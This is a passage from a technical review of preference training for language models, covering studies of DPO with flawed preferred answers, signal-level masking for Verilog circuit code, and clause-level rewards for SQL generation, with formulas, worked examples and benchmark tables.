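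Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per experiment. Averaged over tasks and ranking methods, the share of fully correct answers rose by 4.5 percentage points, although the model had seen no correct answer in training. With the best ranking method and answers from all three models, accuracy on shortest paths rose from 14.2% to 30.3%. Biographies are the clearest case of partly correct answers here. Among those that still contained errors, the average share of supported facts rose from 53.2% to 68.7%. The test sets were small, with about 60 questions or fewer per task.

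More accurate rankings reliably produced better models only on biographies. When the researchers ranked Llama's own answers to the path problems with the true measure, accuracy reached only 18.2%, against 29.2% when they used the pairs that GPT-4o scored furthest apart. One possible reason is that the answers in those pairs differed more, so each pair gave a clearer training signal.

Correct answers still helped where the model could produce them. On the knowledge puzzles, pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised accuracy from 55.5% to as much as 80.5%, while pairs of wrong answers never got it above 62.7%. On the path problems, pairs with a right answer had no such advantage. When those pairs came from Llama's own samples, accuracy reached only 15.3%.

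Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, ran a similar comparison on longer mathematical reasoning. They used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's answers to 3,500 problems to train the 8-billion-parameter version, testing all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. The larger model averaged about 71.1 on mathematics benchmarks before training. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised the average most, to 73.0, and training it to prefer one wrong answer to another raised it least, to 71.9. Even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved the average.

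That last result is hard to explain simply. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, which a final answer reflects only loosely. But some of the gain may also be a general effect of preference training that has little to do with the labels. Geng and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiments by showing that reversed preferences hurt performance, whereas here they did not. The four results also lie within 1.1 points of one another, so they give little basis for ranking the combinations.

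### Evidence that better preferred answers help

Earlier work held that poor preferred answers are the main danger in DPO. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that mistakes in the preferred answer do more harm than mistakes in the rejected one. Training that pushes up a bad answer takes probability from all the others, including the good ones, whereas a language model that has had one good answer pushed down still has many other good answers to give.

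Their method therefore removes pairs during training. Before each pass through the data, the model writes a new answer to every prompt, and a reward model scores it against the preferred answer. If the new answer scores higher, the method drops the pair, so the filter becomes stricter as the model improves. Suppose the reward model were perfect and the preferred answer were the better of two samples from the same supervised model. A third sample would beat it one time in three, so the first pass would drop a third of the pairs. If the preferred answer were the best of 16 samples, the first pass would drop only one pair in 17.

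Morimura and colleagues tested this on small models from the Pythia family. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the filter on an equal mix of better and poorer pairs did as well as one trained without it on the better pairs alone. On a dataset of requests for helpful answers, a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat its supervised starting point in 62.8% of comparisons when trained with the filter and 54.3% when trained without it. Unfiltered DPO still improved the model, so the poorer pairs may still have been useful, though less so than the better ones.

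The strongest evidence that the quality of the preferred answer matters comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained the same Tülu 3 supervised model as Geng and colleagues. They collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, they first kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the preferred answer in three steps. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answer as the preferred one and varied the rejected answer, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

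Improving the preferred answer while the rejected one stays fixed also widens the gap between them. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built more datasets in which either the preferred answer's quality or the gap changed while the other stayed about the same. The table gives gaps in units of the reward model's score.

| What changed | What stayed about the same | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
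|---|---|---|
| Better preferred answers | Gap of about 3.5 | 24.3% to 33.0% |
| Better preferred answers | Gap of about 1.4 | 21.3% to 28.4% |
| Gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | Preferred answers identical | 31.6% to 33.0% |
| Gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | Preferred answers identical | 28.4% to 29.2% |

They also prove that in one setting DPO is almost the same as supervised training on the preferred answers. The preferred answers come from a fixed outside source, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. While β is small, every pair has a weight of about β/2, so the average push from the rejected answers is proportional to

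$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

When the rejected answers are random samples of the model's own writing, pushing them down has no effect on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the push towards the preferred answers remains, apart from a small term that keeps the model near the reference model. The model therefore imitates the preferred answers, including their errors. An experiment agreed with this theory, with a win rate of 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for supervised training on the same answers.

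The proof does not cover the usual procedure, where the rejected answer is the worst of several samples rather than a random one, so lowering its probability does have an effect.

Improving the preferred answers by resampling brings smaller gains. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also started from the Tülu 3 supervised model. They replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples, as judged by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. After a second round, with samples from the improved model, the win rate was 58.6%.

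### Why the findings differ

The results of Pan and colleagues conflict much less with those of Geng and colleagues than they first seem to. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the supervised model had a win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. Training on their poorest pairs, in which a low-quality answer was preferred to the worst one, still raised it to 25.8%. Better preferred answers led to larger gains.

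The range of answer quality probably explains part of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Geng and colleagues found that improving the preferred answers stops helping once they are as good as the trained model's own. Many answers in UltraFeedback come from models of 2023 or earlier, which are weaker than the Tülu 3 supervised model. If the lower quality levels in Pan and colleagues' experiments fall below that threshold, raising them should help according to both sets of results. The small effect Pan and colleagues found from widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers also fits Geng and colleagues' finding that this benefit levels off, provided the gaps were already wide enough. The two studies measured gaps on different scales, so nobody can check this directly.

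The measured effect of quality also depends on the benchmark. It is large on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general conversation. On GSM8K, all the UltraFeedback datasets that Pan and colleagues sorted by level gave scores between 78.6 and 80.8. Geng and colleagues also found the most variation on AlpacaEval 2, where training on their weakest pairs gave a score of 15.8 and training on their best gave 36.1. The difference is much smaller when scores are averaged over eleven benchmarks.

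Poor preferred answers can also lower a model's score on one test while raising it on another, and an average would hide the loss. When Pan and colleagues used the lowest two levels of answers from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose slightly, but the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, fell from 74.3 to 66.5. It fell only to 72.3 when the best answers were preferred.

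Pairs of poor answers may not improve a model much unless the two answers differ widely in score. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares 2,000 pairs of good answers with 2,000 pairs of bad ones, where both answers in a pair had the same score. Training on the good pairs gave a slightly higher length-adjusted win rate with one model (4.2% against 3.3%) and a slightly lower one with another (2.7% against 2.9%).

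The success of delta learning also depends on which models write the answers. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on data from a large pool of models, ranked by a judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. They then rebuilt the dataset several times, each with one larger model writing all the preferred answers and one smaller model writing all the rejected ones. The average change was −0.1 points. Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

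Curci and colleagues blame consistent differences in style. Suppose that the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_w$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_l$. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when it cannot decide, identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_w-p_l|.$$

Suppose all the preferred answers come from one model and all the rejected answers from another, and that 70% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones use bullet points. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models will not reduce that accuracy. DPO can then raise the margin between preferred and rejected answers by learning to use bullet points instead of learning whatever makes the answers better.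 If the pairs come from many models, answers from a model that often uses bullet points are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so bullet points are less predictive.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. It covers seven pairs of models from the same families. The larger model was right more often in every pair, but on reasoning questions it gave the correct answer in only about two thirds of the answer pairs where exactly one was correct. An additional pair, built from two versions of the search model ZeroSearch, lowered the score of the stronger Qwen3-8B by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts.

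### Differences on average and particular errors

These results are compatible if we distinguish the average direction of training from its effect on a particular error. Geng and colleagues prove, in a setting far simpler than a language model, that the average direction can be right even when many individual pairs are wrong. A "student" with weight vector $\theta_0$ sorts random points into two classes, and a vector $\theta^*$ gives the true classes. The student's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$. Two "teachers" with vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ label the points, and the student learns to prefer the labels of the more accurate teacher, $\theta_c$. When all vectors are scaled to length 1, the average update points along $\theta_c-\theta_r$.

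Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between each vector and the truth, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the vectors at right angles to the truth, which represent their errors. A short period of training improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle.$$

The left side depends on how much better one teacher is than the other, not on how good either is. The right side is large only if the better teacher's errors resemble the student's more than the worse teacher's do. Unrelated errors are nearly at right angles in a space of many dimensions, so the right side is close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% help a student that is 80% accurate.

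When the teachers' errors in this example are unrelated, only the better teacher is right on about 27% of the points, and only the worse teacher is right on about 17%. The teachers agree on the remaining points, so the student learns nothing from them. Nearly two in five of the informative pairs therefore push the student towards a wrong label, as component 3 does in the Curie pair. The student still improves because there are more correct pushes than wrong ones, and the wrong ones have no common direction.

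The assumption of unrelated errors is doubtful for on-policy data, where the preferred answer contains the student's own errors. If the student replaces the better teacher, the condition reduces to $\alpha_r<\alpha_0\cos(\theta_0,\theta_r)$. For an 80% accurate student trained to prefer its own labels to those of a 60% accurate teacher with unrelated errors, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.20, so the student gets worse. If the teacher makes the same kind of errors to a greater degree, the right side becomes 0.65 and the student improves. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved when trained to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same family, which presumably has many of the same weaknesses in more severe form.

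Some errors, such as dropped minus signs, recur across many answers. If such an error appears in 30% of preferred answers and 50% of rejected ones, DPO makes it less common on balance. If it appears in only 10% of rejected answers instead, DPO makes it more common, however much better the preferred answers are in other ways. Curci and colleagues' formula applies to these errors as well as to bullet points.

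Geng and colleagues' safety tests may contain an example. Qwen 2.5 3B gives better answers than Qwen 2.5 1.5B in most respects, but it is easier to trick into answering harmful requests, with an average resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1. After DPO on pairs in which the larger model's answer was preferred, the trained model's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. With pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B, where the larger model is more resistant, it fell only to 89.2. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, so the prompts probably account for part of the fall.

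Other errors affect only one prompt, such as a wrong date in one person's biography. No other pair is likely to contain the same mistake on the rejected side, so nothing offsets the training that makes it more likely. Kim and colleagues show that, if a model can adjust each answer separately, an answer's probability rises as long as it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts. For an answer that wins its only comparison, the predicted win rate never quite reaches 100%, so its probability keeps rising, though more and more slowly. A few thousand such errors might hardly affect a benchmark average, but each would matter to a developer who wants correct biographies.

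Most of these studies could not have detected such an effect, because they gave each answer a single overall score. Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings, while Pan and colleagues, Morimura and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used reward models. Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate each chain of reasoning on five qualities, including faithfulness to the problem, accuracy of calculation and whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the pairs that differed most in this last quality gave the most consistent gains, and 5,000 selected pairs did at least as well as the full 16,500. But the judge rated each chain as a whole and did not identify the faulty step.

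Yao and colleagues came closest to measuring the components of an answer, since they counted correct blanks and supported facts. They used the counts to rank answers and to evaluate the trained model, but did not check whether individual errors in the preferred answers reappeared in its output. The share of supported facts in its biographies could have risen because the model made fewer of those errors, or because it made fewer other errors and kept making those.

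## Programs whose parts can be checked separately: circuit signals and SQL clauses

Circuit design allows a cleaner test of whether errors in preferred answers themselves harm the model. A circuit has named outputs, and a simulator can check each one separately, so developers can compare training on the same faulty designs with and without the faulty parts in the loss. *QiMeng-SALV* includes this comparison.

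### Two adders with opposite faults

The basic unit of a Verilog circuit description is the module, which names its input and output signals and states how the circuit computes the outputs. A full adder, for example, adds three single bits and gives the total as two bits, `sum` (the ones bit) and `cout` (the carry). Suppose a supervised model writes the two versions below, where `^` means XOR (exclusive or), `&` means AND, and the vertical bar means OR.

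```
// Version A: sum is right, cout is wrong
module full_adder(input a, b, cin, output sum, cout);
  wire p;
  assign p    = a ^ b;
  assign sum  = p ^ cin;
  assign cout = (a & b) | p;
endmodule

// Version B: sum is wrong, cout is right
module full_adder(input a, b, cin, output sum, cout);
  wire p;
  assign p    = a | b;
  assign sum  = p ^ cin;
  assign cout = (a & b) | (p & cin);
endmodule
```

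Version A sets the carry, `cout`, to 1 whenever `a` or `b` is 1, although a total of 1 needs no carry. Version B gets `sum` wrong whenever `a` and `b` are both 1. Both versions fail a test of the whole module, so that test gives no reason to prefer either. Testing each signal separately finds one right and one wrong way to compute each of `sum` and `cout`.

### From samples to a loss on one signal

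The supervised model in *QiMeng-SALV* is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters. The developers trained it on 135,000 modules, which they obtained by removing those with invalid syntax from a public collection of 165,000 on GitHub. The model wrote five candidates for each description, and the original module served as the reference for them.

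Yosys, an open-source circuit tool, reads the reference module's header and generates random values for the module's inputs. The simulator feeds the same values to the reference and to every candidate. An output signal counts as correct only if it matches the reference on every set of inputs. Two candidates form a pair if at least one signal is correct in one and wrong in the other. This signal is called the contrast signal, and the candidate where it is correct becomes the preferred sample.

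The next step finds the code that determines the contrast signal. Yosys parses each candidate into a syntax tree, and the method uses the tree to build a graph of signal dependencies. It then walks backwards from the contrast signal and keeps the code for every signal it reaches. If the contrast signal is `sum`, the walk goes from `sum` to `p` and on to the inputs. The method keeps the lines that assign `sum` and `p` and drops the line for `cout`.

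Write $S_w$ for the kept tokens of the preferred sample and $S_l$ for those of the rejected one. The loss, which the developers call signal-aware DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\rho_{w,t}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\rho_{l,t}\Big),$$

which is ordinary DPO with a contrast mask. With version A as the preferred sample, training raises the probability of `p = a ^ b` and lowers that of `p = a | b`. The line for `sum` has the same text in both versions, so its two pushes largely cancel. The `cout` lines drop out. Standard DPO would have raised the probability of version A's faulty carry and lowered that of version B's correct one.

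The checks take little computing time. Simulation takes about 0.04 seconds per candidate and parsing about 0.1 seconds. Checking all 675,000 candidates takes about 25 hours on one processor core, or 25 minutes on the 60 cores the developers used. The DPO stage took 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

### How much the mask helped

By working at the level of signals, the developers could keep the 110,000 pairs whose preferred module was only partly correct, adding 42% to the 263,000 fully correct pairs. They then trained the supervised model on different combinations of the two kinds of pair, with and without the mask. The table gives the percentage chance that the model solves a task in one attempt or in at least one of five. RTLLM v2.0 expands the 29 tasks of v1.1 to 50.

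| Preferred modules in the training pairs | Loss | v1.1, one attempt | v1.1, five attempts | v2.0, one attempt | v2.0, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | None | 48.3 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 64.3 |
| Fully correct | Standard | 57.4 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 70.4 |
| Partly correct | Standard | 56.0 | 67.9 | 54.7 | 66.0 |
| Both kinds | Standard | 55.3 | 73.1 | 55.9 | 69.8 |
| Partly correct | Masked | 56.6 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 68.4 |
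| Both kinds | Masked | 62.6 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 71.7 |

Standard DPO on partly correct modules alone raised the one-attempt score on v1.1 by 7.7 points. This agrees with the experiments of Geng and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues, in which faulty preferred answers still improved a model. But when the developers added these pairs to the fully correct ones and kept the standard loss, the faults lowered the score by 2.1 points on v1.1 and 1.2 points on v2.0. Training on the same 373,000 pairs with the mask gave scores 7.3 points higher on v1.1 and 6.1 points higher on v2.0 than training without it.

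The fairest measure of the method's value is its gain over standard DPO on fully correct modules, because a developer without a mask would discard the partly correct pairs. That gain is 5.2 points on v1.1 and 4.9 on v2.0. On v1.1, the method scores 14.3 points above the supervised model, and standard DPO on fully correct modules accounts for 9.1 of those points.

When the training data contained only the partly correct pairs, the mask raised the one-attempt score by 0.6 points on v1.1 and lowered it by 0.6 on v2.0. This does not fit the developers' explanation well, because if the mask works by keeping errors out of the loss, it should help most when every preferred module contains errors. The mask did raise the five-attempt score, by 3.1 points on v1.1 and 2.4 on v2.0. The large one-attempt gain appeared only when the training data also included the fully correct modules.

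A possible reason is that the mask also matters for those pairs. Their preferred modules have no errors to leave out, but their rejected modules may contain correct signals, and standard DPO lowers the probability of these too. A mask that limits the loss to the contrast signals avoids this. It is not certain which pairs the filter affected in this experiment, because the developers describe it as leaving out erroneous signals in preferred samples, while their formula restricts the loss in both samples. The experiment did not include a run with the mask on the 263,000 clean pairs alone, which would show how much of the gain comes from no longer penalising correct code in rejected modules.

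The benchmarks are also small. One task on v1.1 is worth 3.4 points, so the gain of 5.2 points corresponds to about one and a half tasks. The two versions share tasks, so the second result is only partly independent of the first. The developers give one result per setting and don't estimate how much scores vary between training runs. They tested three sampling temperatures, which control how varied the model's answers are, and reported the best score. The gain from the mask is probably real, since it appears in every column, but its size is uncertain.

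### How the trained model compares with others

The finished model solved 62.6% of RTLLM v1.1 tasks in one attempt, about the same as the 62.0% of DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters. On VerilogEval, another benchmark, it scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on problems with machine-written descriptions (81.4% against 77.6%) but lower on problems with descriptions written by people (60.4% against 70.7%).

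Comparisons with other specialised models are weaker evidence of the mask's effect than the table above. The developers retrained CodeV, an earlier Verilog model, from the same base model, and it scored 39.3% on RTLLM v1.1. Their own supervised model scored 48.3%, so 9 points of their final model's 23-point lead over CodeV came before any preference training. VeriPrefer, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for whole modules, scored 53.2%. Standard DPO on clean pairs scored higher, at 57.4%, which suggests that something other than signal-level feedback explains much of the difference between VeriPrefer and the final model.

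Other models have reached higher scores. A 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before it writes code reached 72.9% on RTLLM v1.1 (Zhu et al., 2025, *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*). *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) gives pass rates by problem type for Claude Opus 4.6 that average about 91% on VerilogEval's human-written problems. RTLLM remains harder for general models. In *VHDLSuite* (2026), GPT 5.1 Codex Max solved 87.3% of VerilogEval but 55.2% of RTLLM, where more than a quarter of its attempts did not compile. Test conditions differ between these sources, so small differences between their scores are not meaningful.

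### When two signals share code

Signal-aware DPO works only if the code for one signal can be separated from the rest. Its developers argue that Verilog allows this because the language describes wires and gates that operate in parallel, whereas a Python program runs its lines in order. Two outputs in the same module can therefore be independent of each other.

Outputs computed in parallel are not necessarily independent, because they can use the same intermediate signals. In the full adder, both `sum` and `cout` depend on `p`, so the extraction keeps the line for `p` whichever of the two is the contrast signal.

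This is usually harmless on the preferred side. If `sum` is right on every test, the code it depends on works at least for `sum`, so raising that code's probability makes sense. The loss excludes faults in another signal's own lines, such as the carry in version A.

In a rejected sample, a wrong output shows that some code on the path to it is wrong, but not which line. The loss lowers the probability of all the code on that path, including the correct lines. If the preferred sample has the same correct lines after similar text, the loss also raises their probability, which offsets much of the decrease, but nothing offsets it if the preferred sample computes the signal in a different way.

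Suppose a developer tried to protect correct code by leaving out any line in the rejected sample that a correct signal also depends on. In version B, this rule would drop the faulty line, `p = a | b`, because the correct `cout` depends on it. That line uses "or" instead of "exclusive or", which happens to give the right carry but the wrong sum. The rule would leave only `sum = p ^ cin`, which is correct once `p` is right.

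Shared code can also make training pairs conflict. The two adders form a valid pair in reverse, with `cout` as the contrast signal and version B as the preferred sample. Training on that pair raises the probability of `p = a | b` and lowers that of `p = a ^ b`, the opposite of the pair for `sum`. At the start of training the two effects cancel exactly, because both lines follow identical text. The effects on the remaining lines do not cancel, and they are sensible. After `p = a ^ b`, the model learns to compute `sum` as in version A but to avoid that version's carry.

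Outputs in circuits with memory share far more code than those in an adder. *SeqFeed* (2026), which gives coding agents feedback on how a circuit behaves over time, describes how engineers explain a signal by tracing it back through assignments, enabling conditions and values from earlier clock cycles. In a controller that moves between states, most outputs depend on the register that stores the current state, and therefore on all the code that decides the next state. Extraction would keep nearly all of this code for each of these outputs, so the masked loss would be close to the standard one. Such designs are common, and *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* counts 32 state machines among VerilogEval's 156 human-written problems. *QiMeng-SALV* does not report how much code the signals in its data share, so the extent of the problem in its experiments is unknown.

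Checking signals separately doesn't help when a module has only one output, because no other signal can be right when that one is wrong. This is true even of a wide output. A 32-bit result with a fault in its highest bit is marked wrong, because the check requires the whole signal to match.

*StepPRM-RTL* (2026) scores the reasoning steps that lead to a circuit rather than parts of the circuit's code, arguing that design decisions often span several statements or groups of signals, which makes credit for single tokens noisy. Scoring steps avoids the need to separate the code by signal, but a step has no output that a simulator can test directly.

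### What random tests miss

Simulation can give the wrong result even for an isolated signal. *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out that it covers only some inputs and may miss faults in rare cases. This hardly matters for the full adder, because each faulty output is wrong on two of the eight possible inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about 0.3% of the time. But suppose a circuit should output 1 when two 32-bit numbers are equal. A faulty version that always outputs 0 would pass nearly any purely random test, since two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in four billion tries. Signal-aware DPO could then treat the faulty code as correct and make it more probable.

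Formal equivalence checking is stricter. It either proves mathematically that two circuits behave identically or produces an input on which they differ. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for circuit code, uses Yosys for such checks over a limited number of clock cycles. The method needs a trusted reference and more computing time. *QiMeng-SALV* already has a reference for every prompt, so it could in principle use this method to check doubtful signals.

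Neither kind of check helps if the reference is wrong. A candidate that follows the description would fail against a faulty reference, and its correct code could end up on the rejected side. The references here are modules that people published on GitHub. The developers filtered them for valid syntax but not for agreement with their descriptions, and they list this as the method's main limitation.

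### Finding the faulty clause in a database query

Queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, also divide into parts with separate jobs. `FROM` and `JOIN` choose and combine tables, `WHERE` filters rows, `GROUP BY` collects rows into groups, `SELECT` picks the columns, and `ORDER BY` sorts the result. Developers train models to turn questions into SQL queries, and check each query by running it and comparing its result with that of a known correct query.

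A clause, however, has no output of its own. Every clause contributes to the single table the query returns, so a wrong table doesn't show which clause is wrong. *EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the faulty clause by running the query in stages. It starts with `FROM`, adds the other clauses one at a time in the fixed logical order that databases follow, and records how each addition changes the table. It distinguishes ten kinds of difference, including missing rows, extra rows, wrong order and a wrong number of columns. It then compares the final table with the correct one and flags every clause whose change was of the same kind as the final difference.

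Suppose a question asks for employees in Paris who earn more than 50,000, and the model writes

```
SELECT name FROM employees WHERE city = 'Paris' AND salary > 60000
```

The final result is missing the rows for people who earn between 50,000 and 60,000. The method flags `WHERE` because adding it removed rows. It does not flag `SELECT`, which only changed the columns.

The inference is rough, because a correct `WHERE` clause also removes rows. If a faulty join had dropped some employees, the final result would again be missing rows, and the method would flag the `WHERE` clause even though it was correct. Lee and colleagues accept that results alone cannot always identify a single faulty clause, because that would require deciding whether two SQL queries are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general. They aim instead to reduce the number of clauses that might be at fault.

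The method often flags several types of clause in the same query. Early in training, it flagged `FROM` in 90% of the queries that ran but gave a wrong result, `SELECT` in 73% and `JOIN` in 59%. The rates for all seven reported clause types add up to an average of 3.3 flagged types per wrong query, which fell to 3.0 in the last round of training.

For a query that does not run, the method starts from the database's error message, which may point to the wrong place. In one example, the message names a column in `ORDER BY`, but the fault is an earlier `JOIN` that brought in a table without that column. The method therefore traces the column's name back through the earlier clauses and flags those that refer to it or define it.

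The verdicts become rewards for reinforcement learning.

| Outcome | Flagged clauses | Other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | None | +1.5 |
| Wrong result | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Query does not run | −1.5 | −0.5 |

All tokens in a clause $c$ share its reward $r_c$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{c}\sum_{t\in c}\big(r_c-\beta D_t\big)\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $D_t$ is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A positive reward makes a clause more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

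Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder model this way on 5,000 questions. It scored 71.3% on the development set of BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large databases, compared with 68.5% when every clause of a query received the same reward. Clause-level rewards for queries that returned wrong results contributed more than those for queries that did not run. The advantage was largest on questions BIRD rates as challenging, where the model scored 63.9%, compared with 58.3% for two standard reinforcement learning methods with whole-query rewards. The advantage on moderate questions was about one point.

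The exact size of the rewards mattered little. Halving the reward gap between flagged and unflagged clauses still gave 70.8%, and doubling it gave 70.9%. Resampling the test questions 10,000 times showed that luck in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the overall gain. That test does not cover variation between training runs, but the result suggests that roughly identifying which clauses may be wrong is better than treating the whole query as wrong.

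### Training a model to score clauses

In *CAPER*, Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a trained model as the checker. They make its training examples of good and bad clauses in two ways. They take a query that gave the right result and corrupt part of it, keeping the corrupted version only if its result changes. They also take a failed query, find the first clause that differs from the known correct query, and replace it with the correct clause. Both methods produce a better and a worse clause that follow the same beginning of a query, and the researchers collected over 90,000 such pairs.

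Repairing failed queries may produce some false labels. Most queries can be written correctly in many ways, so a clause can differ from the known answer without being wrong. The method also keeps any repaired query that runs, whether or not it returns the correct result.

A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learns from the pairs to give each clause a score $f$. Its loss has the same Bradley-Terry form as the one behind DPO:

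$$\mathcal{L}=-\,w\,\log\sigma\big(f(c^{+})-f(c^{-})\big),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the better clause and $c^{-}$ the worse one. The weight $w$ lies between 1 and 2 and depends on how close the worse clause is to the fault in the query's syntax tree.

Ban and colleagues tested the scorer on failed queries that they had kept out of its training. It ranked the faulty clause first in 84.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random guessing. But the original Qwen3.5 model reached 82.8% when simply prompted to find the fault, so the training added little to the model's ability to locate errors. The main benefit of the training may be to turn this ability into a number that reinforcement learning can use.

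The researchers then trained a second copy of Qwen3.5 to write queries, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method samples several answers to a question, eight in this case, and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. In *CAPER*, each clause earns half its score $f$, and the last clause earns an extra 0.5 if the whole query gives the right result. The training signal for clause $k$ also includes later rewards,

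$$G_k=r_k+\gamma\,r_{k+1}+\gamma^2 r_{k+2}+\dots,$$

where the constant $\gamma$ discounts rewards that come later. A bad choice of tables in `FROM` thus shares the blame for the failures it causes further on. A correct `FROM` also shares the blame for an unrelated mistake in `WHERE`, though comparison with other samples that have the same `FROM` should even this out.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on BIRD's development set and the test set of Spider, an older benchmark. For the voting column, the model wrote eight queries and the most common result was taken as its answer.

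| Training | BIRD, one query | BIRD, vote of eight | Spider test, one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 57.6 | 61.3 | 78.7 |
| Reward for the whole query | 60.2 | 62.2 | 81.6 |
| Rewards for clauses | 63.6 | 69.6 | 82.6 |
| Rewards for tokens | 57.4 | 60.5 | 79.2 |

Rewarding individual clauses beat rewarding the whole query by 3.4 points on BIRD with one query and by 7.4 points with voting, but by only 1.1 points on the Spider test set. The researchers ran each kind of training once and reported no error bars. They also reported a gain on Spider's development set, but this is harder to interpret because about 5% of the scorer's data came from that set.

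Token rewards might have worked much better with a more accurate way of judging tokens, so their poor result does not show that tokens are too small a unit. A token received its own reward only if the known correct query had the same token at the same position. One extra word near the start shifts everything after it, so a correct query could receive almost none of these rewards, although it still received the reward for a correct final result.

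The absolute scores in *CAPER* and *EXPO-SQL* are not comparable. Both papers report BIRD results for SQL-R1, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, using a vote over eight outputs, but *CAPER* reports 56.6% and *EXPO-SQL* reports 66.6%. This difference is larger than either method's gain from clause-level rewards.

### What a reward can do that a mask cannot

A mask selects which tokens count towards the loss, but whether their probability is pushed up or down still depends on which answer in the pair is preferred. A reward sets that direction separately for each component. The two adders illustrate the difference, with version A as the preferred sample and `sum` as the contrast signal.

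| Signal | Standard DPO | Signal-aware DPO | Reward for each signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum` (right in A, wrong in B) | A up, B down | A up, B down | A up, B down |
| `cout` (wrong in A, right in B) | A up, B down | No push | A down, B up |

With the mask, the model can learn about the carry only from a second pair in reverse order. With rewards, it learns both lessons at once, but they would need a rule for the shared line that defines `p`, because in version B that line belongs to both a right signal and a wrong one. SQL methods avoid this difficulty by assigning every token to exactly one clause.

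Rewards also do not require one sample to succeed where another fails. If all five candidates for a circuit get the same output wrong, signal-aware DPO has no correct version to compare them with, so the model learns nothing about that output. *EXPO-SQL* uses a single query per question, so it can lower the probability of a faulty clause even if the model never gets that clause right. However, it cannot supply the correct clause, which the model has to generate in a later sample.

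Another benefit of fresh samples is that they reflect the model's current errors. The pairs in *QiMeng-SALV* come from the supervised model and stay the same throughout training, so they may contain errors that the model has stopped making. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it changes, so those errors seldom appear.

Rewards depend more heavily on the checker than masks do. If the checker wrongly flags a correct component of the preferred sample, a mask only loses some useful data, whereas a negative reward trains the model to produce that component less often. *EXPO-SQL* must penalise correct clauses fairly often, given how many clauses it flags. With a learned scorer, the model may also learn to write clauses that score well without being right, although *CAPER* reduces this risk by rewarding a correct final result.

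The checker also has to run throughout training. In *EXPO-SQL*, database calls took under 3% of the time for each training step, but *CAPER* has to run a 9-billion-parameter model at every clause.

Neither SQL experiment fully separates the benefit of locating an error from the benefit of a more informative score, because their baselines treat a query with one small mistake much like one that is entirely wrong. *SQL-ASTRA* (2026) gives partial credit to a whole query, scoring it between 0 and 1 by how well the columns of its result match those of the correct result. Combined with a method for aggregating scores over several attempts, this brought a 5% gain on BIRD over a reward of 0 or 1, without identifying which clause was wrong. Comparing clause rewards with a graded score for the whole query, using the same model and data, would show how much locating the error adds.

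## Leaving wrong sentences out of the loss

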